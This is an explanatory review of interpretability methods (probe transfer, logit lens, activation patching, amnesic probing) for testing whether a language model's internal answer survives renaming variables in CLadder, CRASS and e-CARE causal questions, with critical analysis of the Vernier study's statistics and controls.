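# Does a language model's answer state survive a change of wording? Probe transfer and activation patching as tests

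## What is being tested when a model answers two wordings of one question differently?

A large language model produces text by assigning a probability to every possible next piece of text, based on the text so far. These probabilities depend on the exact wording of the prompt, so two prompts with the same meaning can produce different answers. Researchers call this prompt sensitivity. It matters to anyone who uses a benchmark score or a single reply as evidence of what a model knows.

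Counting changed answers shows how often rewording changes a model's answer, but not where in the model the change arises. The model may compute the same result from both wordings but fail to turn one of them into the right word, or it may compute different results from the start. To tell these cases apart, researchers record the model's internal state when it answers, then compare or swap the states that two wordings produce. *Vernier* (Yu, 2026) did this with questions about cause and effect, in which symbols such as X1 and X2 replaced the English variable names. The study ran several kinds of internal test on the same pairs of prompts, which is rare, and it is the main case here.

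### From prompt to answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words: one Llama model needs four tokens for "Colosseum", an example from Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*. The model looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token, and a stack of layers then revises these vectors step by step. The vector at one token position after one layer is a hidden state. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes the revision as a running sum, in which each layer adds two contributions to what is already there:

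new state = old state + attention output + feed-forward output

The feed-forward part works on each position separately. Attention moves information between positions, but a position can only use information from itself and earlier positions. If a prompt states some probabilities and then asks a question, the hidden states at the positions of the probabilities contain nothing about the question. The last position can use information from the whole prompt, which makes it a natural place to measure.

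After the last layer the model normalises the hidden state at that position and multiplies it by an output matrix, which holds one set of weights for each token in the vocabulary. The result is a score z for every token, and the softmax function turns scores into probabilities:

P(token t) = exp(z_t) / Σ_v exp(z_v), where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary

The model makes this calculation at every position, but the answer begins with the prediction at the last position in the prompt, which Yu calls the decision token. A layer's depth is its position as a fraction of the stack, from 0 at the input to 1 at the output, so layer 32 of a 40-layer model is at depth 0.8. At depth 1, the first token of the answer depends only on the decision token's hidden state. At depth 0.5, it can also depend on hidden states elsewhere in the prompt, because attention in the remaining layers can still bring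 in information from them.

Hidden states differ between wordings. In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu (2026) measured the distance between the states of same-meaning prompts in eleven small models. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), the distance grew from almost zero in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. They contrast this with an image classifier, in which the states for pictures of the same class get closer together through most of the layers. Distance alone is weak evidence that the answer state has changed, because late hidden states tend to be longer vectors, which by itself increases the distance, and a vector with thousands of components can move a long way without changing how strongly the model favors "yes" over "no".

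### The alarm question, twice

CLadder, which Zhijing Jin and colleagues released in 2023, is a program that generates yes/no questions about cause and effect. It picks a causal graph and some probabilities, computes the correct answer by formula, and writes the problem as a short story. Clarke, Karn and colleagues count ten types of question on three "rungs" in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026): observational (how likely things are, and what goes with what), interventional (what happens if someone changes something) and counterfactual (what would have happened otherwise).

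One observational item concerns a husband and an alarm clock. The husband sets the alarm with probability 77%. If he sets it, it rings with probability 76%, and if he does not, with probability 26%. Is a ringing alarm less likely than a silent one overall? The two routes to a ringing alarm add up:

P(ringing) = 0.77 × 0.76 + 0.23 × 0.26 = 0.645

A silent alarm has probability 0.355, so the correct answer is no.

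The other wording replaces "husband" with X2 and "alarm" with X3. The model reads that the probability of X3 set by X2 is 77%, and must then decide whether ringing X3 is less likely than silent X3. The percentages, the arithmetic and the answer stay the same. The replacement is imperfect because X3 appears in two variables, whether the husband sets the alarm and whether it rings, and only the remaining words "set" and "ringing" distinguish them. Those words also give a reader a fair chance of guessing what X3 is.

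A prompt view is one of several wordings of a question that share the same meaning and correct answer. The original view (P0 in the study) uses English names, and the placeholder view (P1) uses symbols. The lexical gap is accuracy on the original view minus accuracy on the placeholder view, in percentage points. Changes in opposite directions cancel, so if rewording makes ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, the gap is zero.

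### Where the placeholders come from

The substitution comes from *Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026), which tests whether models reason from the causal structure of a CLadder question or rely on familiar pairs such as smoking and cancer. CLadder stores a list of variable names with each item. Yu and Zhou's program replaces every occurrence of those names, including plurals, starting with the longest, and leaves numbers, causal terms and function words unchanged.

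Five models of 3.8 to 14 billion parameters lost 7.6 points on interventional questions and 2.7 on counterfactual ones. On observational questions, such as the alarm item, they lost nothing (−0.4). Larger models did only slightly better, with an average interventional gap of 6.7 points across nine models of 70 billion parameters and more. On CLadder items whose variables had invented names from the start, the gap of the five smaller models disappeared. Yu and Zhou take this as confirmation that familiar words drive the effect. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, on those items, two of the five models gave the same answer almost every time and the other three scored near chance, so rewording could not lower their accuracy much.

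Two further benchmarks, CRASS and e-CARE, pose everyday causal questions with multiple-choice answers. They come without a list of variables, so the program replaces every noun. The average gap on CRASS was 27.0 points for the smaller models that gave varied answers and 29.6 for the larger ones. A CLadder item states the probabilities needed to answer it, but a CRASS item relies on what the reader knows about the things it mentions. For example, whether a dropped X1 would have broken depends on whether X1 is a glass or a cushion. Replacing the nouns removes some of the facts needed for the answer, so it is hard to accept Yu and Zhou's view that this is the same structure-preserving operation as on CLadder. In line with this, items with more replaced nouns flipped more often, though the correlation was modest (0.23 on CRASS, 0.15 on e-CARE).

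The reworded CLadder items also contain unintended errors. In one item the premises still refer to people who "drink coffee", but the question has become "Will X2 coffee increase the chance of ringing X1?", so the reader must work out that X2 means drinking. Yu and Zhou acknowledge such ungrammatical results but judge them too mild to explain the gap, because the gap is strongly concentrated in certain question types and topics. That argument has some force, but the three flipped items they print, chosen for the largest fall in the model's confidence, all contain an awkward or broken substitution.

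### Lost, or misread?

Yu contrasts two explanations of the lexical gap. The first, information loss, is that the placeholder view no longer gives the model the content it needs. The second, misaligned read-out, is that the hidden states still contain that content, but the later steps that turn a state into an answer don't use it as they do for the original view.

To separate the two explanations, Yu fine-tunes the model until the gap closes, then examines what has changed inside it. If the placeholder view lacks the content, training can close the gap only by memorising answer patterns, suppressing the effect of the names, or lowering accuracy on the original view. If the model merely misreads the content, accuracy on the placeholder view should rise without falling on the original. The decision-token states of the two views should also become more alike, and the story's content should stay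 recoverable from the placeholder view. Yu adds that copying the decision-token state from the original run into the placeholder run should transfer the answer.

This last prediction does not distinguish between the accounts, because even if the placeholder state lacks the answer, copying in a state that has it would repair the reply just as well.

The placeholder state may also hold a readable but opposite answer, a possibility that neither account describes. In that case, the model computes "yes" where it previously computed "no", and its read-out works correctly. The right answer in the original view may itself depend more on the names than on the arithmetic, as Yu and Zhou suspect. If so, the placeholder view has lost only an association that happened to produce the right answer.

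### What the decision token might carry

Much of the confusion goes away once one asks which content is supposed to survive. Take a model that answers "no" to the alarm question in the original view and "yes" in the placeholder view. At least three things might be present in its state at the decision token:

- story content, meaning what the prompt is about, here an alarm and someone who sets it;
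- answer identity, meaning which answer the model gives, right or wrong, here "yes" in the placeholder run;
- the correct answer, "no", which follows from the 0.645.

A state can carry any one of these without the others. For example, the placeholder state may still show traces of an alarm story while it leads to "yes", in which case the story content has survived but the answer has not. On CLadder, the numbers and the graph determine the correct answer, not the story.

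A model's hidden states often contain information that its reply doesn't show. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reviews work that recovered grammatical structure, world knowledge and, where the reply was false, the correct answer. In *Structured but Silent* (2026), classifiers reading the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B identified the capabilities a query required in 94% of cases, while the model identified them in 68% when asked in words. So a model can reply wrongly even when its hidden state contains the correct answer. Whether this happens when a variable is renamed is an empirical question, and each internal test addresses a different part of it.

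A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a label from a hidden state. It computes a weighted sum of the state's components for each label and picks the label with the highest sum. Probe transfer is the accuracy of a probe trained on one view and applied, without retraining, to another. The label in Yu's probe is the family of variable names in the story (one of the eleven most frequent, or "other"), so its accuracy measures how well the probe recovers story content. A high score shows that the label is available in the hidden states, but not that the model uses it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge caution about drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information. A low score may mean that the content is absent or, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out, that it is present in a form that only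 a more complex classifier can extract.

The logit lens passes an intermediate hidden state through the model's own final normalisation and output matrix, as if it were the last hidden state. This shows which answer scores highest at that depth. Lincroft and colleagues note that later layers can still change that answer.

Activation patching is an intervention in which researchers record a hidden state from one prompt, the donor, and then run another prompt, the recipient. They replace the recipient's state at one layer and position with the recorded one and let the remaining layers finish. Yu mostly uses the original view as donor and the placeholder view of the same item as recipient. Patch agreement is the share of items on which the patched placeholder view gives the same answer as the unpatched original view. It measures only whether the answers match, so copying a wrong answer counts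 as a success. *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026), which studies how models work out the results of computer code, makes a related distinction between what a probe can recover from a state and what the rest of the model can decode from it.

### The Vernier study

Yu tested nine instruction-tuned models (trained to follow requests) from five families: Qwen2.5 in five sizes from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Phi-3-mini and Gemma-2-2B. All are small and rather old by the standards of late 2026. Yu used the first 1,500 items of CLadder's common-sense section for training and the next 200 for testing. Yu also used 200 items each from CRASS and e-CARE, whose questions were of a kind absent from the models' training.

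The fine-tuning is paired training: the model sees both views of each item with the same correct answer. It adjusts only a small set of added weights, by a technique called LoRA, and minimises

loss = error on original view + error on placeholder view + disagreement between the two

The disagreement term is a symmetric KL divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are, in this case the model's probabilities for the possible answers. Yu presents the training as a way to see what changes when the two distributions converge, not as a way to improve models.

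Closing the gap between the two wordings on CLadder is weak evidence that a model reasons better. Clarke and colleagues found that four open models scored between 52% and 64% before training on 2,000 CLadder examples and above 80% afterward. A random forest, a simple statistical classifier, reached 87% using surface features such as which of the first two probabilities is larger. Changing "alarm" to X3 doesn't affect those features, so a model that learns to use them will do well on both wordings.

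Scoring looks only at the first token of the answer, and only at the permitted answers. For a yes/no item,

P(no) = exp(z_no) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

Scoring answers by token probabilities suits the internal tests because it ties the answer to a single hidden state. If the model wrote out its reasoning first, its answer would depend on that text, which would break the tie. But the measured answer may differ from the one the model would write when generating freely. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports that one model scored 86.6% on a cybersecurity test by token probabilities and 45.7% by generated text, while another scored 59.2% and 85.9% respectively. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) traces much of the prompt sensitivity in the literature to probability scoring and rigid answer matching.

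Results in the placeholder studies probably also depend on how answers are scored. Yu and Zhou found that Qwen2.5-7B chose the same option for every CRASS item, so it scored 32.9% in both views and showed no gap. Yu recorded 84.5% and 50.5% for the same model. The results most likely differ because the earlier study averaged the log-probability over all tokens of each option, while the later one compared option tokens at the first position.

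Before any fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B produced these results in Yu's tests:

| Benchmark | Items | Original view | Placeholder view | Lexical gap (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLadder | 200 | 62.5% | 54.5% | 8.0 | 3.0 to 13.0 |
| CLadder | 1,000 | 55.3% | 53.4% | 1.9 | −0.6 to 4.4 |
| CRASS | 200 | 84.5% | 50.5% | 34.0 | 26.5 to 41.5 |
| e-CARE | 200 | 81.5% | 58.5% | 23.0 | 15.5 to 30.5 |

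The 8-point gap on CLadder shrinks to 1.9 points on the larger sample, with an interval that includes zero. Another evaluation of 1,000 items in the same paper gives a gap of 2.4 points, with an interval whose lower bound is zero. Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-8B show gaps of 1.0 to 2.2 points on 1,000 items, and their intervals also include zero. Yu therefore treats the closing of the CLadder gap as a sanity check and relies on CRASS for the behavioural evidence.

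Yet rewording changes more answers than the accuracy gap suggests. The significance test reported for the 200 items depends on how many answers changed from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right. Its value fits 22 and 6, so about 28 answers changed, or 14%. The same reasoning gives roughly 160 changed answers for the 1,000 items, or 16%. In the larger sample the gains and losses nearly cancel, as one would expect from a model that is not far above guessing.

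This matters for the internal tests because Yu ran the probe, the logit lens and nearly all the patching on CLadder. Most of the items in those tests, about 172 of the 200 for Qwen2.5-7B, received the same answer in both views before any intervention. An average over all 200 therefore mostly reflects items with no disagreement to explain, and high agreement after patching has to be compared with the agreement that already existed. Because accuracy is so close to chance, the answer a state carries is also often wrong. The large gap is on CRASS, where the rewording may have removed needed facts from the text. Yu tried fixed corrections to the hidden states on CRASS but reports no probe, logit-lens or patching results for it.

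## Can a probe trained on one wording read the other?

Fine-tuning could close the lexical gap by teaching a model to ignore what a question is about. Yu checks for this by testing, before and after paired training, whether a linear probe can still recover the story behind a CLadder item at the decision token with the variable names removed.

### Fit, freeze, score

Yu runs the model on the original view and records the hidden state h at the decision token after each layer. Every item has a label, the family of its variable names. At each layer, a multinomial logistic regression learns to predict the label from the state. It has a weight vector w_c and an offset b_c for each class c, and it turns scores into probabilities with the same softmax function that the model uses for tokens:

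P(class c | h) = exp(w_c · h + b_c) / Σ_k exp(w_k · h + b_k)

Yu fits the probe by choosing the weights and offsets that make the true labels of the training items as probable as possible. Yu then runs the model on the placeholder view, applies the probe to the new decision-token states without refitting it, and counts how often the most probable class is correct.

There are twelve classes, including "other". Yu does not explain how an item with several names, such as the husband and his alarm, gets a single label. The label also does not include the yes-or-no answer. Because the correct answer follows from the percentages, the probe could identify the family of every item in a model that answers at random, or fail on every item in a model that always answers correctly. Probe transfer in this study therefore does not directly measure answer identity.

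At the final layer, the probe scored as follows on the placeholder view of the 200 test items:

| Model | Before paired training | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 0.615 | 0.655 | +0.040 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.480 | 0.695 | +0.215 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.590 | 0.680 | +0.090 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.585 | 0.705 | +0.120 |

Each item adds 0.005 to the score, so the gain is 43 items for Qwen2.5-7B and 8 for Phi-3-mini. Yu gives no confidence intervals. Treating a model's two scores as independent samples gives a margin of error of about 0.09 for each difference. This is probably too wide, because both scores come from the same items. With that margin, the gains for the 7B and 32B models are clear, the 14B gain is borderline, and the Phi-3 gain could easily be noise.

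Probe transfer rose after paired training, and on Qwen2.5-7B it rose almost as much without the consistency term. If the training had worked by erasing the story from the placeholder state, transfer should have fallen toward chance. The rise is therefore decent evidence against erasure, but much weaker evidence that the story has anything to do with the lexical gap. For three smaller models, Yu reports only the change in transfer: +0.29 for Qwen2.5-3B, +0.07 for Gemma-2-2B and −0.09 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Qwen2.5-3B gained the most, yet its lexical gap was 0.5 points both before and after training. Gemma's gap went from 9.5 points to −2.0, with accuracy rising in both views, but its transfer barely changed, so easier access to the story probably didn't close the gap.

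### How can a probe find names that are gone?

In the alarm question, the words left around X3, such as "set" and "ringing", make it easier to guess. Other items reveal even more. For example, one from Yu and Zhou still mentions patients, a drug and "X3 a sister", where X3 replaces "having".

The most likely explanation for the transfer is that such leftover words reveal the story, though Yu did not test this. CLadder reuses the same stories with new numbers, so a probe trained on the original view can learn that states with traces of "ringing" usually belong to the alarm family. The same traces are present in the placeholder view, so the probe could transfer even if the model has not inferred that X3 is an alarm. If the model has inferred this, its state might resemble the one that the word "alarm" produces, but the probe's accuracy does not show which happened.

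A classifier that uses only the text would be a useful check on the probe. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, ran one for probes of evaluation awareness, meaning a model's recognition that a prompt is a test. The classifier used word counts and no hidden states, and it separated test prompts from ordinary requests with an AUROC of 0.993. AUROC is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. With shuffled labels, the classifier's AUROC fell to 0.515. A high probe score on those prompts is therefore poor evidence that a model recognises tests, because vocabulary alone separates the classes.

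The equivalent for Yu's probe would be a word-count classifier fitted on the original prompts and scored on the placeholder prompts. If it reached 0.70, the probe would have found nothing in the hidden states that isn't visible in the text. Probes sometimes detect more than vocabulary, but how much more depends on the prompts. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes for harmful requests clearly beat a word-based comparison on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching. Much of that advantage disappeared on an independent set of prompts, where the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

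Leftover words also make it harder to distinguish information loss from misaligned read-out. If they explain the transfer, the placeholder prompt never lost the topic of its story, and the probe result shows that attention carries some of those words' content to the last position. The prompt did lose the name itself, along with whatever the model associates with it. A model that had relied on those associations would lack information it needed, even though the topic was still recoverable.

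### Is 0.480 a high score?

Guessing would score 0.083 if the twelve classes were equally common, but they probably aren't, and "other" collects every name outside the top eleven. A probe that always chose the largest class would score that class's share of the items, which can be large. In *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020), a 19-class probe for named entities was right 93.5% of the time, but one class covered 86.1% of the words. The paper's probe for grammatical dependencies scored only 76.0%, but that is a far better result because its largest class covered just 11.4%.

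Yu gives no majority-class rate. If "other" made up half of the test items, always guessing "other" would beat the probe's transfer accuracy of 0.480. Yu's text and tables also omit the probe's accuracy on the original view, so the size of the loss is unclear. A transfer accuracy of 0.480 would be a large drop from 0.95 but a very small one from 0.50. The same uncertainty applies to the 0.695 after training, because fine-tuning may have changed how well a probe can read the story from the original view.

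Low transfer can also occur when the story is fully present. Suppose that renaming moves every decision-token state by the same vector d. The score of class c becomes

w_c · (h + d) + b_c = (w_c · h + b_c) + w_c · d

so each class gets a fixed bonus or penalty, the same for all items. These constants can make one class win almost everywhere while the differences between items remain intact. Something similar happens with the probes for harmful requests. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, probes fitted on a base model ranked prompts about as well in two models derived from it, although the relevant direction had turned by up to 35°. But a decision threshold set on one dataset did not work on another. Accuracy, the measure that Yu uses, depends on thresholds as well as ranking.

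The direction can also change with the wording. Noël wrapped identical task texts in 36 combinations of wording and computed a direction for evaluation awareness from each. At the last token, two directions from the same wording but different items had a cosine of 0.98, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular, while two from different wordings had a cosine of 0.35. These wordings differed more than a CLadder item and its placeholder twin do, so the figures don't apply directly to CLadder. But they show that a direction fitted on one wording can be nearly the same across items and still fit another wording badly.

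Yu does not report a probe fitted and scored on the placeholder view alone, which would show whether the story is there in some other linear form. Without one, the rise after paired training could mean either that the placeholder state contains more of the story or that it contains the same amount in a form closer to the original view's. Yu's word "alignment" fits the second reading well, but the claim that story content becomes "more recoverable" holds only for a probe fitted on the original view.

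### Memorised items and random labels

Yu does not state how many items the probe was trained on, or whether they were separate from the 200 test items. A hidden state in Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 components, and a linear classifier with that many weights per class can normally fit any labels on 200 items, or even 1,500, unless a penalty keeps its weights small. An item's placeholder twin has the same percentages and the same question. If the probe was trained on the original view of the test items, it could therefore match the combination of 77%, 26% and 76% to a memorised label without using the story.

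The remedy is to split the data by item, so that no item is used for both fitting and scoring the probe, even in different wordings. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) cross-validate on CLadder this way, keeping each prompt in the same fold as its counterpart with cause and effect reversed.

Random labels give a more general check. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag and trained probes to predict it. Nothing about language connects a word to its random tag, so a probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which. They call the difference between accuracy on the real task and accuracy on this control task selectivity. On the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model, two kinds of probe looked equally good at real parts of speech, but only one of them was selective:

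| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

Comparing two sets of hidden states by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse the result. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Yu also compares two sets of hidden states, from a model before and after fine-tuning, and uses raw accuracy.

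A control has to test for the specific shortcut that a probe might use. Ding and Zhang worried that their probe, which predicts a yes/no label, might learn which pairs of cause and effect go with which label. They therefore assigned each pair a random bit and trained control probes to predict it. The controls averaged 0.64 to 0.69, well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, presumably because 13 of the 31 pairs occurred in both the training and the test data. The real probes scored 0.30 to 0.36 higher. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the suspected shortcut was a state's position in the text, because success rates differed between positions. The control therefore shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on one model and 0.263 on the other.

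A useful control for the name probe would shuffle the labels among items, fit a probe on the original view, and score it on the placeholder twins with the same shuffled labels. If this probe beat the best constant guess, it would be recognising individual items. Giving each family a random label would not work as a control, because it would only rename the twelve classes.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises selectivity, arguing that fixed random tags create a rather trivial task that is unlike natural language and that a pure memoriser solves best. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when a random model replaced the trained one, so the control score depends on the hidden states as well as on the probe. This makes selectivity hard to read as a pure measure of how well a probe can memorise, but researchers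 still need to know what a probe scores when there is nothing real to find.

### Readable does not mean used

Even if all these controls came out well and the placeholder state did contain the story, the model might still not use it to choose between yes and no.

Elazar and colleagues tested this distinction by removing information from BERT, a model that predicts words from their context. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property from the hidden states, deleted the directions it relied on, and repeated the process until no new classifier did meaningfully better than always guessing the most common class. Then they measured how well BERT still predicted words. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

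A probe identified fine-grained parts of speech with 89.5% accuracy. Removing that information cut word prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%, while removing random directions cut it to 56.5%. Another probe identified the start of a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for always guessing the most common answer, but removing that property barely changed word prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Across the six properties studied, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing the property hurt word prediction.

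Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) corrected part of this in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. They repeated the experiment for three properties and found that the original removal method deletes too much. For two of the three, including fine-grained parts of speech, random deletions did more harm than targeted ones, so the damage did not show that the model used those properties. Gentler methods gave a clear result. When mean projection removed a single direction per class, word prediction fell to 65.4% for fine-grained parts of speech, compared with 93.9% after random deletions. The researchers had no data to retest phrase boundaries. But the original method deleted too much and still did no damage there, which is fairly strong evidence that the model was not using phrase boundaries at that point in the network, though it may have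 used them in an earlier layer.

A state can also affect the answer when probes read it only weakly. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) applies probes and activation patching to an image model that counts objects. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count only weakly from the positions of the objects, but copying the state at one of these positions into the model's run on another image could change its answer. In the final layers, probes recovered the count from these positions more than 90% of the time, but copying their states had no effect. At the position where the model produces its answer, its counterpart to the decision token, probes also passed 90% in the middle layers, well before copying the state there had any effect. The study tested one small model on only 20 pairs of synthetic images, but it clearly shows that a high probe score and an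 effect on the answer can occur in different places.

There is a more specific reason for caution about Yu's figures, which come from the final layer. No further computation follows except normalisation and the output matrix. With u_yes and u_no as that matrix's weights for the two answers, the model's preference is

z_yes − z_no = (u_yes − u_no) · h_normalised

Only one direction in the state affects this difference. Telling twelve name families apart can take up to eleven independent directions, and all of them may be perpendicular to that one. A final-layer probe could then identify every story perfectly from information that can no longer affect the choice between yes and no.

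Yu did not test whether removing the name-family directions changes the model's answers. One could project them out of the decision-token state at several depths and, for comparison, project out the same number of random directions. If removing the name-family directions did not change the answers to either wording, the story content at the decision token could not explain why the model answers the two wordings differently, however well the probe transferred.

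## Does a probe for the answer itself survive rewording?

Yu's probe predicts what a story is about. A probe that predicts "yes" or "no" would test more directly whether the answer survives rewording. Researchers have built such probes for causal questions and for true and false statements, and many work almost perfectly on one wording but badly on another. A probe can score badly on the new wording for at least three reasons, even if the hidden states still contain the label.

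### Three failures in two dimensions

Suppose that a hidden state has only two components, a and b. In the original wording, "yes" states are centered on the point (2, 0) and "no" states on (−2, 0), with normally distributed scatter that has a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. A probe uses a as its score and predicts "yes" when the score is above zero. On the original wording, it is right 97.7% of the time and has an AUROC of 0.998.

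The direction that separates the answers may rotate. If it rotates by 60°, "yes" states move to (1, 1.73) and "no" states to (−1, −1.73), so the average scores shrink from 2 and −2 to 1 and −1. The frozen probe keeps half of the separation, since cos 60° = 0.5. After a 90° rotation it keeps none, because the whole difference lies in b.

All the states may instead shift together. Adding 3 to every state's value of a moves the "yes" states to around (5, 0) and the "no" states to around (1, 0). Most "no" states now score above zero, so the probe labels nearly every state "yes". The order of the scores doesn't change, so a threshold of 3 would restore the old accuracy.

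The probe may also have learned the format. Suppose that b records whether a prompt is multiple-choice, and that in the training data all of the "yes" items are multiple-choice and none of the "no" items are. The "yes" states then lie around (2, 4) and the "no" states around (−2, −4), and the best probe computes a + 2b, which depends mostly on format. If the new wording swaps the formats, "yes" states lie around (2, −4) and score 2 − 8 = −6 on average, so the probe is almost always wrong, even though a still separates the answers as well as before.

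| Change of wording | Frozen probe, accuracy | Frozen probe, AUROC | New probe, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7% | 0.998 | 97.7% |
| Rotation by 60° | 84.1% | 0.921 | 97.7% |
| Rotation by 90° | 50.0% | 0.500 | 97.7% |
| Shift by 3 | 57.9% | 0.998 | 97.7% |
| Formats swapped | 0.4% | below 0.001 | over 99.9% |

Reporting AUROC alongside accuracy helps distinguish a shift from a rotation, because moving every state by the same amount can lower accuracy but leaves the order of the probe's scores, and so the AUROC, unchanged. Fitting a new probe on the new wording tests whether the label is still readable. Neither check detects whether a probe relies on format, since a new probe can learn the new format just as easily. To test for that, researchers have to vary the format and the label independently.

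### The given answer and the correct one

At depth 1, the output matrix is a probe for the answer the model gives, and it always survives rewording because its weights are the same for every prompt.

High scores for such probes are therefore unsurprising within one model. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, moved probes between models. They described each state by its angles to the states of 300 shared example prompts, so that states with different numbers of components could be compared. At the last position of a multiple-choice prompt, probes for the option that a model was about to choose reached 0.983 to 0.999 AUROC on models they were not fitted on. Probes for the correct option were less reliable, even on the same prompts. On two-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions,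 they averaged 0.731 on a new model, compared with 0.891 for probes fitted on that model.

### A readable answer and a wrong reply

Ding and Zhang fitted a linear probe for the correct answer to states at the last prompt position, using CLadder items that agree with common sense. They then applied it without retraining to 80 items whose premises contradict common sense, such as a story in which smoking prevents lung cancer. Across nine models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the probe recovered the answer that the story supports in 97% to 100% of cases. The models' own yes/no replies were right in 35% to 53% of cases, and reading intermediate states through the model's own output matrix did little better than guessing.

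Ding and Zhang conclude that the model holds the right answer internally but reverts to common sense in its reply. Their figures make the claim about the reply doubtful. A model that followed common sense would get nearly all the ordinary items right and nearly all the anti-commonsense items wrong, but Qwen2.5-7B scored 53.7% on the ordinary items and 50.0% on the anti-commonsense ones. Qwen2.5-1.5B and DeepSeek-7B answered "yes" every time. These results look more like guessing with a preference for one word.

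The form of the reply also mattered a lot. In one analysis, Qwen2.5-7B was right on all 80 items when it chose between an arrow from cause to effect and one from effect to cause. The correct arrow was always option A, so always choosing A would have scored just as well. A preference for A probably doesn't fully explain the result, because the same model chose A less than 40% of the time when the options were "Yes, c causes e" and "No, c does not cause e".

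The probe's label is also a problem because, as Ding and Zhang acknowledge, it partly coincides with the format of the question. Each item has a forward question (does c cause e?) and a reversed one (does e cause c?), and the probe learns to separate them. If the stories tend to mention a cause before its effect, for example, a probe could separate the two questions by whether they follow the order of the story, without using any evidence. The probe scores are multiples of 1/160 and the reply scores are multiples of 1/80, which suggests that Ding and Zhang scored the probe on both questions of each pair and the reply on only one. The signal also appears very early, with a probe fitted and tested on ordinary items in Qwen2.5-7B reaching 0.988 after layer 4 of 28.

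Ding and Zhang therefore base their claim on a more controlled test. They wrote six families of 24 items each in which, for example, a causes b directly, or both have a common cause, or the word "cause" contradicts the evidence. In two of the families the observed probabilities match, and only information about an intervention distinguishes them. On Qwen2.5-14B the probe classified every item correctly, but so did the model itself, which answered "yes" to all 48 items with a direct cause and to none of the other 96. The test is good evidence that the hidden state carries the correct answer, but not that the state and the reply differ, since both were correct on every item.

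### Five wordings of the same items

To see whether the probe depended on wording, Ding and Zhang rephrased the 80 anti-commonsense items with five templates: the original, a short version, a passive one, an indirect one and a Chinese translation. A probe fitted separately on each template reached 0.963 or more every time. They then applied each probe unchanged to the other four templates. All of these results come from layer 16 of Qwen2.5-7B. The diagonal below gives each probe's accuracy on held-out items of its own template:

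| Probe fitted on | Original | Short | Passive | Chinese | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.963 | 0.956 | 0.838 | 0.688 | 0.781 |
| Short | 0.838 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.713 | 0.719 |
| Passive | 0.500 | 0.631 | 0.981 | 0.500 | 0.938 |
| Chinese | 0.550 | 0.806 | 0.562 | 0.975 | 0.569 |
| Indirect | 0.500 | 0.656 | 0.750 | 0.450 | 0.981 |

The average off the diagonal, where a probe is tested on a template it wasn't trained on, is 0.672. This is low, especially as the same 80 items appear in every template, which would give some help to a probe that merely recognised individual items. Transfer is also uneven, with the probe from the original template doing much better on the other templates (0.816 on average) than the probe from the indirect one (0.589).

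The table shows that none of these five probes found a single direction that works across templates. Ding and Zhang infer that no such direction exists, which is a stronger claim than the table supports. Because there are far more components than prompts, many directions separate the two classes perfectly, and each fit produces only one of them. A probe fitted on all five templates at once might have found a shared direction, but Ding and Zhang report no such probe.

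Part of the failure may come from a shift of all the states rather than a change in direction. Four cells in the table are exactly 0.500. If the prompts divide evenly between forward and reversed questions, a probe that gives every prompt the same label scores exactly that, whereas random guessing on 160 prompts would do so only about 6% of the time. The table is also asymmetric, since the original probe scored 0.838 on the passive template but the passive probe scored 0.500 on the original. The angle between two directions is the same both ways, so rotation alone doesn't readily explain this difference, but a shift could. AUROC would settle the question, but Ding and Zhang report only accuracy.

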